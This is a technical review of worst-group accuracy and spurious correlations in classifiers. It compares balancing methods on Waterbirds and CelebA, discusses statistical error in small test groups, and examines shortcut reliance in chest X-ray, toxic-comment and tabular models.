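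In these experiments CFKD also retrained only the last layer, starting from the same networks as DFR. It reached 88.3% on Squares, so the network had learned a useful core feature and DFR failed there for lack of suitable data. Delzer and Bender took the DFR images from the original training set so that every method had the same data, and they acknowledge that this probably made DFR less effective. The Squares network already classified all of its training images correctly, so those images could provide little information about which features work on new ones when the last layer was retrained.

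Delzer and Bender gave CFKD an important advantage in the comparison by training the second network on data with balanced groups, which provided information that the other methods lacked. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. On one version of a dataset of tissue images from two hospitals, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while DFR raised it to 60.5%.

### The cost in average accuracy

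Delzer and Bender mainly compare the mean of the four group accuracies, which does not show any loss of accuracy in a population made up mostly of the majority groups. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports both average and worst-group accuracy for several methods. Their own method, SAGE, sorts images into clusters without using group labels, generates synthetic images of the rarer clusters for training, and retrains the last layer on a balanced synthetic set.

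| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.8% | 73.2% | 95.5% | 44.6% |
| DFR | 93.3% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |
| Group DRO | 92.0% | 89.9% | 93.9% | 88.9% |
| SAGE | 93.5% | 89.5% | 90.1% | 85.7% |

On CelebA, each method lowers average accuracy, by between 1.6 and 5.4 points. On Waterbirds, each raises it, but the balanced backgrounds in the test set can hide a loss under the training proportions. DFR's accuracy was at least 92.9% in every group and 93.3% on average. Even if DFR did best in the groups most common in training, its average with the training proportions could be at most about 93.7%. Earlier ERM networks reached about 97% with those proportions, so DFR's apparent gain of 2.5 points would become a loss of more than three.

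Part of the drop in average accuracy on CelebA is avoidable. DFR lost 4.2 points, but Group DRO had an average accuracy 2.6 points higher than DFR's and a slightly higher worst-group accuracy. Subsampling can lower average accuracy in another way, since a classifier trained on 3.4% of the images may learn less about every group.

Another part of the increase in average error comes from balancing the classes, and better training would not remove it. Suppose a single Gaussian feature separates blond from non-blond faces, with means of ±1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. If 15% of the faces are blond, the lowest possible average error is 4.3%, while the threshold for balanced classes gives 6.7%. This difference of 2.4 points arises without any spurious attribute, and it is more than half of the increase in average error with DFR on CelebA.

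Whether the remaining increase in average error is unavoidable depends on the core features. If they are noisy, as in the earlier Gaussian model with two features, using the attribute lowers the average error, and some increase remains without it. If they determine the label perfectly, the average error need not increase at all. For real photographs, nobody knows the lowest average error possible at a given worst-group error. The results therefore show that some increases are unnecessary, but not that the smallest increase found so far is the minimum.

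A developer also doesn't have to balance the groups completely. In that Gaussian model, the first reductions in the weight on the spurious attribute raised the average error only slightly.

### What balancing leaves in place

Balancing can close the gap without making the worst-group error low. In the Gaussian model, the best rule for balanced groups still has an error of 15.9% in each of the four groups, because balancing doesn't make the core feature less noisy. Lowering the error further would require clearer images or better features.

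Balancing adds no new information about small groups. Whether a developer reweights the 56 images of waterbirds on land or discards images from the larger groups, the classifier still has only 56 examples of that group. They may not include enough species, poses or lighting conditions to represent the group well.

Some groups are also harder than others. After subsampling, the worst group in CelebA still had an error 4 points above the average. The test set has 180 blond men, so sampling error could explain some of that difference. The rest could come from harder images or from what the network learned. A network can remain sensitive to the attribute even without imbalance, as the control network did in Nagarajan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment.

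Errors in the recorded attributes can also leave the true groups unbalanced. Delzer and Bender note that CelebA's labels are known to be inconsistent and sometimes wrong. If annotators had recorded 1% of the 22,880 blond women as men, the mislabeled women would make up about 16% of the 1,387 images labeled as blond men. A subsample with equal recorded groups would then contain fewer blond men than any other group.

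## Measuring worst-group error with small groups or a missing attribute

### Sampling error in one group

A group's measured error is an average of zeros and ones, one for each of its test examples. If the true error is e, each example is a mistake with probability e and has variance e(1 − e). The average over n independent examples has variance e(1 − e)/n, so its standard error is

√(e(1 − e)/n)

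For the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set, the measured error has a standard error of 3.7 points when the true error is 50%. For the average error over all 19,962 test images, the standard error is 0.15 points when the true error is 5%. Reducing the standard error for blond men to one point would take 2,500 images of them.

The results of Sagawa and colleagues confirm the count of 180 images. In their benchmark comparison, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 47.8% for ERM, 83.3% for reweighting and 88.9% for group DRO, with standard errors of 3.7, 2.8 and 2.3 points. Those standard errors are consistent with any group size from 179 to 183, but only a group of 180 gives a whole number of correctly classified images for all three accuracies (86, 150 and 160).

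Some published improvements in worst-group accuracy amount to only a few more correctly classified images. Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss in group DRO, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. They did this to give small groups more influence, since models tend to overfit them more. Worst-group accuracy rose by 5.9 points on Waterbirds, well beyond sampling error. On CelebA it rose from 86.7% to 87.8%, which means the model correctly classified two more of the 180 blond men.

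Many papers report only the standard deviation over several training runs. That figure leaves out the sampling error of the test set, because every run uses the same test images. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports a worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 88.5% ± 1.2 for group DRO and 89.8% ± 1.3 for its own method. The test sample alone gives each figure a standard error of about 2.3 points. Part of that error cancels when two methods are tested on the same images, but the difference between these two still amounts to only about two more blond men classified correctly.

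### Bias in the highest of several estimates

Each group's estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the four is not. Whichever group has the worst luck tends to determine the maximum, so the expected maximum is at least as high as the true one. For example, suppose that a classifier has a true error of exactly 10% in every CelebA group:

| Group | Test images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
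| Non-blond woman | 9,767 | 0.30 points |
| Non-blond man | 7,535 | 0.35 points |
| Blond woman | 2,480 | 0.60 points |
| Blond man | 180 | 2.24 points |

The highest of the four estimates is then about 11.1% on average, so a classifier with no gap appears to have a gap of about 1.1 points. Most of this comes from the blond men, who have the highest estimated error in roughly four out of ten samples. When chance makes their estimate low, another group has the highest estimate, so the underestimates do not cancel the overestimates. If the same number of images were split equally among the groups, the bias would be only 0.4 points.

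The bias almost disappears when one group's true error is much higher than the others'. In *Just Train Twice*, an ERM network has an error of 52.8% on blond men and 10.9% on blond women, a difference of about 11 standard errors, so blond men would be the worst group in practically any sample. The bias therefore matters most for methods that make the group errors nearly equal.

It also grows quickly when researchers cross several attributes, since each extra two-valued attribute doubles the number of groups. With m equal groups, the highest estimate exceeds the true error by somewhat less than √(2 log m) standard errors, and each standard error grows with √m because the groups shrink. With 20,000 test examples and a true error of 10% everywhere, the bias is:

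| Groups | Examples per group | Standard error | Bias of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5,000 | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 16 | 1,250 | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 64 | about 312 | 1.7 points | 4 points |

Real groups are unequal in size, which makes the bias larger. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with 64 CelebA groups, they avoided this bias by measuring its accuracy on the original four groups.

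### Intervals and pooled estimates

A common confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval works badly for small groups with few mistakes, and it has zero width if the classifier makes no mistakes. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of the true error instead of from the estimate. For 20 mistakes on 180 blond men, the Wilson interval runs from 7.3% to 16.5%.

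A confidence interval for worst-group error has to account for all the groups at once. One way is to divide the allowed 5% chance of missing the true value equally among the groups, which gives each of four groups a 98.75% confidence interval. The true worst-group error then lies between the highest lower limit and the highest upper limit, with at least 95% confidence. If the measured error were 10% in all four CelebA groups, that range would be 9.3% to 17.0%.

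Pooling reduces the noise by moving each group's estimate toward the mean of the groups. If the groups' true errors vary around their mean with standard deviation τ, and a group's estimate has standard error s, the estimate gets weight τ²/(τ² + s²) and the mean gets the rest. Suppose the mean is 10%, τ is 3 points, and the measured error for blond men is 15% with a standard error of 2.7 points. The weight is then about 0.56, and the pooled estimate is 12.8%.

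Four groups are too few to estimate τ well, and pooling can hide the failure that worst-group error is meant to detect. A model that adds one effect for the label and another for the attribute would do particularly badly, because it cannot represent errors that depend on whether the two match. *Just Train Twice* reports such errors for ERM on Waterbirds. They are 0.7% and 3.7% in the two majority groups, where the background matches the bird, and 26.7% and 27.4% in the minority groups, where it does not. Pooling is safer for additional attributes, such as eyeglasses, if the four original groups keep separate estimates.

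Collecting more test examples from small groups doesn't require such assumptions. MultiNLI's standard split leaves only about 5% of the examples for public testing, so Sagawa and colleagues reshuffled the data and put 20% in the validation set and 30% in the test set. The standard error of their worst-group accuracy was then about 1.5 percentage points.

### Training twice and choosing by the worst group

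Developers also use worst-group error to choose between versions of a model. This requires attribute labels for the validation data even if training does not use them, as in *Just Train Twice* (JTT). JTT first trains a network with ERM for a limited number of passes through the data, T, and puts the training examples that the network misclassifies in an error set. It then trains a new network with each example in the error set repeated λ times. The idea is that a briefly trained network has learned the attribute but has not yet memorized the exceptions.

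On Waterbirds, the chosen settings were T = 60 and λ = 100. The error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. The reported shares imply roughly these counts for the other groups:

| Group | Training images | In error set | Share of images in second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 13% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 16% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 48% |

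Only 19% of JTT's error set came from the smallest group, and more than half were waterbirds on water, a majority group. Repeating these examples in training still nearly removed the correlation between bird and background, lowering the odds ratio from about 359 to less than 2. It also raised the share of waterbirds from 23% to 64%, overcorrecting the class imbalance. Removing waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each example with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%, which suggests that the mixture of groups mattered more than the particular images.

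The method depends on choosing the right settings. *Just Train Twice* compares worst-group test accuracy when researchers choose settings by average or by worst-group validation accuracy. Besides JTT, the comparison includes Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased network alongside the final one, and CVaR DRO, which trains on the examples with the highest loss:

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
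|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

ERM tuned for worst-group accuracy reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. JTT tuned for average accuracy did worse on both. Tuning for average accuracy usually led to a weaker L2 penalty and longer training, which allow a network to memorize the repeated examples.

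The breadth of the hyperparameter search also matters. *Just Train Twice* tried three combinations of learning rate and L2 penalty for ERM on Waterbirds, while Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and reported a worst-group accuracy of 85.5%, nearly 13 points higher. Both selected settings by worst-group validation accuracy. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed, but a new method can appear to gain 10 points only because its ERM baseline was tuned less.

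Choosing the best of many models by their accuracy on a small group tends to overstate the chosen model's accuracy. If 50 models all had a true accuracy of 85% on blond men and made independent mistakes, the best would score about 91% on the 182 blond men in the validation set. Real models share many mistakes, which reduces the effect. A separate test set removes this bias from the reported figure, but the choice of model still depends partly on luck.

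The balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set make choosing settings easier than usual. With the training proportions, the set would have about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133, and the standard error of a 15% error rate on that group would rise from 3.1 to 9.5 percentage points. When *Just Train Twice* reduced the validation set to a twentieth of its size, leaving about seven waterbirds on land, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 76.0%. The same reduction on CelebA left about nine blond men, but worst-group accuracy did not fall. Perhaps the CelebA candidates differed so much that nine images were enough to distinguish good settings from bad ones.

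### Choosing a model without group labels

*Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (Li, Liu and Hu, 2023) stops training when the difference in validation accuracy between the classes, called ClassDiff, is smallest. Calculating ClassDiff requires only the class labels. Each class's accuracy is a weighted average of its groups' accuracies, so ClassDiff cannot exceed the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups.

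ClassDiff can be small even when worst-group error is high, because a network can fail about equally often on both minority groups. In *Just Train Twice*, the ERM network was 86.3% accurate on landbirds and 84.5% on waterbirds on the Waterbirds test set, which has balanced backgrounds. ClassDiff was therefore less than 2 points, but the worst-group error was 27.4%.

Li and colleagues nevertheless found that ClassDiff fell as worst-group accuracy rose in all their experiments, including some with classes of equal size. They used it with their two-stage method, BAM, which adds an adjustable offset to each training example's scores in the first stage. The offset can lower the loss on a hard example, so the network is less likely to memorize it. Choosing by ClassDiff instead of worst-group accuracy lowered BAM's worst-group accuracy from 89.2% to 89.1% on Waterbirds and from 83.5% to 80.1% on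 CelebA.

These results still depend partly on group labels, because BAM took many of its settings from JTT, whose researchers had chosen them by worst-group accuracy. However, BAM is less sensitive to stopping time. Extending the first stage from 80 to 120 passes lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 82.2% to 68.9% without the offsets, but accuracy stayed between 88.5% and 88.8% with strong offsets.

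### When nobody recorded the attribute

Suppose a classifier gets 60 of 1,000 waterbirds wrong, and 100 of the birds share a property that nobody recorded. If the mistakes are unrelated to the property, the error is 6% both among those 100 birds and among the rest. If all the mistakes fall among the 100, the error in that group is 60%. The images, labels and predictions can be identical in both cases. Worst-group error is therefore not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind cannot determine it without an assumption that links the missing property to something observable.

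Assuming a size for the group gives only an upper limit on its error, which is the average error divided by the group's share, as derived earlier. For the ERM network in *Just Train Twice*, that limit is 100% for blond men, while their measured error is 52.8%.

CVaR DRO applies the same idea in training by minimizing the loss on the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. These examples need not belong to the group of interest. On Waterbirds, between 1% and 10% of them were waterbirds on land, and the proportion kept changing during training. JTT's fixed error set worked better. Recomputing that set every 10 passes gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when recomputing it every 50.

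The examples a network misclassifies early in training can guide training, but they cannot be used to measure that network's worst-group error. Its error on them is 100% whatever the true groups are, because they were selected for being misclassified.

Clustering assumes instead that the missing attribute separates the examples of a class in the network's representation. GEORGE (2020) treats such clusters as groups and trains with group DRO. Its worst-group accuracy was 76.2% on Waterbirds and 52.4% on CelebA, only about 4 to 5 points above ERM in *Just Train Twice*.

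Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, work out when a simple split would succeed. In their model, an input consists of a spurious feature B·a, a core feature equal to the label y, and noise. If the attribute matches the label with probability ρ, the mean input of class y is ((2ρ − 1)B·y, y, 0). They assign an example to the minority if it is closer to the other class's mean than to its own. The squared distance to its own mean minus the squared distance to the other is

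−4·[1 + (2ρ − 1)·B²·a·y]

This is always negative for majority examples, where a·y = 1. For minority examples, where a·y = −1, it is positive only if (2ρ − 1)·B² is greater than 1. B must therefore exceed about 1.05 at ρ = 0.95 and about 2.24 at ρ = 0.6. If the spurious feature is weaker than this, every example lies closer to its own class's mean and the split identifies no minority examples, even though a classifier may still rely on the feature.

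Some methods assume instead that the simplest feature is the spurious one. The same paper points out that this assumption fails on Colored MNIST if the task changes from recognizing digits to recognizing colors. The classifier should then use color, but only someone who knows the purpose of the task can determine that.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) looks for minority examples after training. The method blurs each training image and flags it if the network's prediction changes, on the theory that memorized examples are fragile. On Waterbirds, it flagged about 70% of the images in each minority group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Because the majority groups are so large, only 37% of the flagged images belonged to a minority group.

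Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network with these four inferred groups balanced. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. The inferred groups gave about four fifths of the improvement that the true groups gave. The 5-point gap is more than twice its standard error from the test sample, but the experiment used one dataset and one training run per method, so another run could change the result.

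Labeling the attribute for a few examples can remove much of the guesswork. Nam and colleagues trained a network on a small labeled sample to predict the attribute, then used its predictions in group DRO. When the sample was 5% of CelebA's validation set and included only eight blond men, worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, close to the 88.5% obtained with full labels.

The predicted attributes are much less reliable for measuring error. With this sample, the predictor classified 75.7% of blond men as men and 92.7% of blond women as women. At those rates, the predicted group of blond men in the test set would contain 136 men and 181 women. If the predictor's mistakes were unrelated to those of the hair-color classifier, the ERM network from *Just Train Twice* would appear to have an error of about 29% on blond men instead of 53%. A developer who knew how often the predictor confused men and women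 could correct for this, but eight blond men are too few to estimate that rate well.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Labels can also be wrong, which affects a small group most when members of a much larger group can be mislabeled into it. CelebA's test set has few blond men but 7,535 non-blond men. The group DRO network with an accuracy of 88.9% made 20 mistakes on blond men. If annotators had wrongly marked 20 non-blond men as blond, about one in 380, those labels could explain every mistake. Delzer and Bender warn that CelebA's labels are inconsistent, which makes such a rate plausible but does not establish it. Dark blond and light brown hair may have no clearly correct label.

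In Waterbirds, the label depends on a list of species. Kingfishers count as landbirds because they are neither seabirds nor waterfowl, although many of them live beside water and catch fish. A classifier that classified kingfishers as waterbirds would have a higher measured error on landbirds, even if its predictions did not depend on the background at all.

For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues followed the usual practice of removing sentence pairs on which the annotators reached no consensus. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also excludes some of the most ambiguous pairs from the measured errors.

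Rechecking the labels of only the images that a classifier gets wrong would bias the measured error downward, because corrections could remove mistakes but never add any. A group of 180 blond men is small enough for a developer to recheck in full. The developer also needs to check a sample of the men labeled non-blond, since some of them may be blond.

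## The gap in medical, text and pretrained models

Waterbirds has a spurious correlation by design, but in hospital data a similar correlation can arise from treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air, and the drain shows up on later X-rays. A classifier trained to detect pneumothorax (the label) can therefore score well partly by detecting drains (the attribute). Patients with a collapsed lung and no drain form a minority group, and they need the diagnosis most because nobody has treated them yet.

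### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined an existing network in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. The network had been trained without correction for groups on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain, and then recorded which test cases had a drain.

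The researchers measured AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of error. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumothorax gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The network's pneumothorax predictions were right 90% of the time in the subgroup with drains and 60% in the subgroup without.

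Oakden-Rayner and colleagues put the share of pneumothorax test cases with a drain at 80%, which doesn't quite fit their other figures. If both subgroup AUCs use the same images without pneumothorax for comparison, the overall AUC should be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. A share of 59% would give the reported 0.87. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, count drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax cases in CXR14's test set, or 63%. The test images or the annotators may have differed, but the minority group, cases without a drain, could be larger than 20%.

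### Why subgroup AUCs can hide reliance on the drain

A subgroup's AUC also depends on which images without pneumothorax it uses for comparison. Suppose that a classifier's score is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, plus 1 if the patient has a pneumothorax and plus 1 if there is a drain. Compared with images that have neither, pneumothorax cases with a drain have an AUC of 0.92 and those without one have an AUC of 0.76. But if each subgroup is compared only with images of the same drain status, the drain raises the scores of the cases and the comparison images equally, so both AUCs are 0.76.

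The four group errors still reveal the reliance. With a threshold of 1.28 for every image, they are:

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 24% | 61% |
| No pneumothorax | 39% | 10% |

### Pretrained X-ray models

Newer models are first trained on much larger collections of images. Some, such as CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining), learn to match images with text. They can then classify an image from a written prompt without further training. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six such models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. They used two prompts for each disease, "Chest" followed by the disease's name and "Chest No Findings", and the model's probability depended on which one matched the image better.

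Five of the six models did better on pneumothorax cases with drains than on those without. Their area under the precision-recall curve, rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, was 0.09 to 0.30 higher on the cases with drains. CXR-CLIP was the exception, but its accuracy was already too low to drop much. On another dataset, its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

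Pedersen and colleagues instead took MedCLIP, one of the same six models, kept its image encoder fixed and trained linear classifiers on the encoder's outputs, using CXR14. The final classifier had an AUC of 0.839 overall, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The difference of 0.028 is far smaller than the 0.17 found in 2019, but it is weak evidence of improvement. Their counts also split the images without pneumothorax by drain, so each AUC may compare only images with the same drain status, which would hide the drain's effect, as in the example above.

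The drain labels for those images are also doubtful, because another network produced them. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found that three showed a drain but were labelled as having none.

*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that can be converted directly into group errors. It compares eight pretrained image encoders on 4,758 X-rays, half of them with pneumothorax. Drains appear in 74% of the images with pneumothorax and 11% of those without, an odds ratio of about 22, which is somewhat higher than in CelebA.

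They trained a single linear layer on each encoder, then looked at the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces, 457 with a drain and 138 without. The table shows the share of these cases that the classifier missed, as a median over five test sets. For the last column, they also fine-tuned the encoder.

| Encoder | AUC, all images | Missed, drain | Missed, no drain | Missed, no drain, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
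| Ark+ | 0.964 | 6.1% | 51.7% | 41.4% |
| MedImageInsight | 0.958 | 3.3% | 50.0% | 28.0% |
| CheXagent | 0.954 | 6.7% | 48.0% | 55.2% |
| RAD-DINO | 0.915 | 6.5% | 48.3% | 62.1% |
| MedSigLIP | 0.913 | 4.4% | 50.0% | 53.1% |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.877 | 16.3% | 50.0% | 53.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.871 | 13.3% | 56.0% | 62.1% |
| DINOv2 | 0.870 | 16.2% | 41.7% | 50.0% |

A supplementary table in the paper labels the underlying figures as AUC, but the main text describes them as sensitivity (the share of cases detected). The main text must be right, because every figure for cases without a drain is a whole number of cases divided by 24, 25, 28, 29 or 32. These denominators add up to 138.

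Each test set has so few cases that the differences between encoders in the last two columns are mostly noise. The differences between cases with and without a drain, 25 to 47 points before fine-tuning, are much too large to be noise. Li and colleagues describe the results without a drain as no better than random guessing, which overstates the failure. Random guessing that misses half the cases also flags half of the healthy images as diseased, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.96 is unlikely to do that.

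DINOv2 and SigLIP2 learned from general images, while the other six encoders had medical training. Most of the medical encoders missed far fewer cases with a drain than the general ones, but they were no better on cases without a drain. Better features therefore raised the overall AUC without helping the minority group, the cases without a drain. After fine-tuning, only Ark+ and MedImageInsight improved significantly on this group.

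### A model that learned drains as a separate finding

A commercial X-ray system did not show the gap. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a network trained to detect 124 findings, including chest drains. On 2,557 studies labeled by three specialist radiologists, its AUC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981. On the studies without a drain, the AUC was no more than 0.05 lower, the margin the researchers had chosen as clinically significant.

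This result is informative even though a subgroup AUC can hide reliance on drains, because the comparison was with the AUC for the whole test set, which such reliance would have raised. Learning to recognize drains as a separate finding may have helped the network distinguish them from the disease. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* also calls mistaking drains for pneumothorax a known bias, and credits manually annotated training images with reducing it in another system.

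Seah and colleagues did not train the same network without the drain labels, so better data or a better network could also explain the result. Most of them worked for the company that sells the system, although Oakden-Rayner was also a co-author. The test images came from the same population as the training images, and only 65 of the ordinary pneumothoraces had no drain.

### Harder cases and noisier labels

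A gap between subgroups does not by itself show that a classifier relies on the attribute. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report gaps with other likely causes. A network for hip fractures detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are harder for anyone to see. On a dataset of bone and joint X-rays, another network's AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Only 60% of the images with that disease were labeled "abnormal", so some of the network's apparent errors may have been correct.

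Untreated pneumothoraces could also be harder to see, since doctors may leave small ones alone. Li and colleagues partly controlled for this by comparing only small ones. They also trained models to outline the collapsed area and measured the overlap with the true outline, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. With the encoder fixed, Ark+ scored 0.276 without a drain and 0.226 with one, and the other encoders also did about equally badly on both. If cases without a drain were much harder to see, the models should have outlined them less accurately than cases with one.

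This evidence is limited because the outlining models were given only images with a pneumothorax, so their task did not include detecting one. The overlap score is also very sensitive to small shifts when the area is tiny.

A better check uses the images without pneumothorax. If pneumothorax cases without a drain are harder to detect, the network should miss more of them, but that gives no reason to expect more false alarms on images with a drain and no pneumothorax. Reliance on the drain predicts both kinds of error, as in the table of four group errors above. Label noise could produce the same pattern only if the wrong labels were correlated with the drain, so radiologists should also relabel all four groups.

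Researchers can also change the correlation and keep the test images the same. They could start with the training set in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), where 75% of pneumothorax cases and 25% of the other images have a drain, an odds ratio of 9. They could then train a second network on the same number of images, with drains equally common in both classes, and compare the two networks' errors on pneumothorax cases without a drain. Any error that disappeared would be due to the correlation. The rest would need another explanation, such as difficulty, label noise or too few examples.

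Such experiments still depend on the drain labels. In this training set, a network assigned many of them, and the researchers kept only the images on which it was most confident. The drains in those images are probably the easiest to see, so the effect could be larger than in ordinary hospital images.

When retraining is impractical, a statistical model can adjust for known differences between cases, as *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* does for mammograms. Architectural distortion, a disturbance of the normal pattern of breast tissue, made missed abnormalities more likely even after adjusting for breast density, race and age. Those three factors are therefore a less likely explanation, but the distortion could still be harder to see, and the model cannot adjust for differences that nobody measured.

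Seah and colleagues faced the same ambiguity. Their network's AUC fell most for patients who were not upright, the only subgroup they tested that was not among the 124 findings. They regard this as circumstantial evidence that detailed labels help, but acknowledge that a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

### Toxic comments and identity words

In the CivilComments dataset of online comments, abusive comments often name the demographic group they attack, so a classifier may treat the name itself as a sign of toxicity. It would then flag harmless comments in which people discuss their own religion or sexuality.

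The usual classifier for this dataset is BERT, which was pretrained on books and English Wikipedia, according to *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). Such general pretraining does not remove the gap on text. Sagawa and colleagues measured a gap of about 17 points for BERT on MultiNLI, and Idrissi and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of only 61.3% for ERM on CivilComments.

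Identity words may explain only part of the failure on CivilComments, since balancing the classes alone also helped. The error in each group would help separate the effect of identity words from that of class imbalance. A classifier that relies on identity words should make errors on harmless comments that mention an identity and on toxic comments that don't. If the problem is that toxic comments are rare, the classifier should miss many of them whether or not they mention an identity.

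### Tables of data

Pretrained models now exist for tables too. Besides the simulation described earlier, Kim and colleagues tested TabPFN-3 and several similar models on five public datasets, on subjects such as credit-card default and online shopping, and on ACS Income, which uses census survey data from three American states. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, has no pretraining and serves as a baseline:

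| Model | Five datasets, mean | Five datasets, worst group | ACS Income, mean | ACS Income, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 72.88% | 46.03% | 79.13% | 66.05% |
| TabICL | 73.56% | 47.52% | 79.62% | 66.75% |
| TabPFN-3 | 73.75% | 47.94% | 79.64% | 66.80% |
| TabFM | 74.15% | 48.46% | 79.63% | 67.11% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 74.39% | 49.26% | 79.79% | 67.10% |

The mean weights the four groups equally, so it is not average accuracy, and the gap between worst-group and average accuracy could be larger or smaller than the gap from this mean. The ACS Income figures are for models trained and tested in the same state. On the five datasets, the worst-group accuracy of the best pretrained model in the table was about 3 points higher than XGBoost's but still 25 points below the model's own mean.

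The training objective made a much larger difference than the choice of model. Fine-tuning TabPFN-3 on the average loss left its worst-group accuracy at 48.00%, but when Kim and colleagues instead applied their small worst-group adjustment, it rose to 72.57%. The adjustment left the rest of the model unchanged, so the model already represented much of what it needed to classify these rows. Balanced retraining of the last layer led to a similar conclusion for image networks.

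This doesn't show that a spurious correlation caused the original gap. The new objective may also have corrected for rare classes, which can raise the mean over equally weighted groups while lowering average accuracy.

Some real datasets have only a small gap. Gourabathina and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on two sets of hospital records, without pretraining or correction for groups. On MIMIC-IV, which covers intensive care, accuracy was 80.0% on average and 72.1% in the worst group. On GRACE, an international registry of heart patients, accuracy was 95.1% on average and 93.3% in the worst group. The highest of several error estimates is biased upward, which could explain part of a difference as small as the one in GRACE.

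### Group shares when the pretraining data are unknown

The Waterbirds training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land, but it is often impossible to count the corresponding group in a pretrained model's data. The developer may not have released the data, and even public data may not record the attribute. CheXpert, for instance, is part of MedCLIP's pretraining data but has no drain annotations of its own. Annotating a sample would give an estimate, but the datasets can be very large. BiomedCLIP was trained on 15 million image-text pairs.

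The groups may also be undefined. For example, a caption that mentions a drain but not the lung does not assign the image to either class. TabPFN's pretraining raises a different problem because its tables are synthetic and contain no real borrowers or shoppers to count.

A developer can still count the groups in the data used for the final step, such as the X-rays used to train a linear layer or the labeled rows that TabPFN-3 takes as input. Those counts describe only part of the data the model has learned from. A model that classifies from a prompt alone has no final-step data, so a developer cannot use the majority fraction or the odds ratio to predict how strongly it will rely on an attribute.

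The bounds on worst-group error don't have this problem, since they use each group's share of the test population. But pretraining can make the test less reliable. CheXagent's pretraining included the dataset that Li and colleagues used for pneumothorax, so the model's results may be better than they would be on images outside its pretraining data.

### Does more pretraining weaken reliance on the attribute?

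Larger and more varied pretraining could plausibly reduce the gap. A model trained on images of collapsed lungs from many hospitals, with and without drains, should learn better core features and rely less on the drain as a cue. Pham and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks did better on the worst group in Waterbirds, and two of the eight X-ray encoders improved on untreated cases after fine-tuning. But this benefit is limited, since encoders with the best overall AUC still missed about half of the small, untreated pneumothoraces when only a linear layer was trained, and pretrained tabular models barely improved on decision trees.

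Less optimistically, pretraining may reduce reliance on familiar attributes, such as backgrounds, but leave or create reliance on attributes that the old benchmarks don't test. Developers who choose models by their worst-group error on a benchmark would encourage this. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that protecting the known groups can fail to protect one that the developer has omitted. With two groups, a classifier that has a lower risk than the ERM classifier on the known group must have a higher risk on the omitted one, because ERM already minimizes the average risk.

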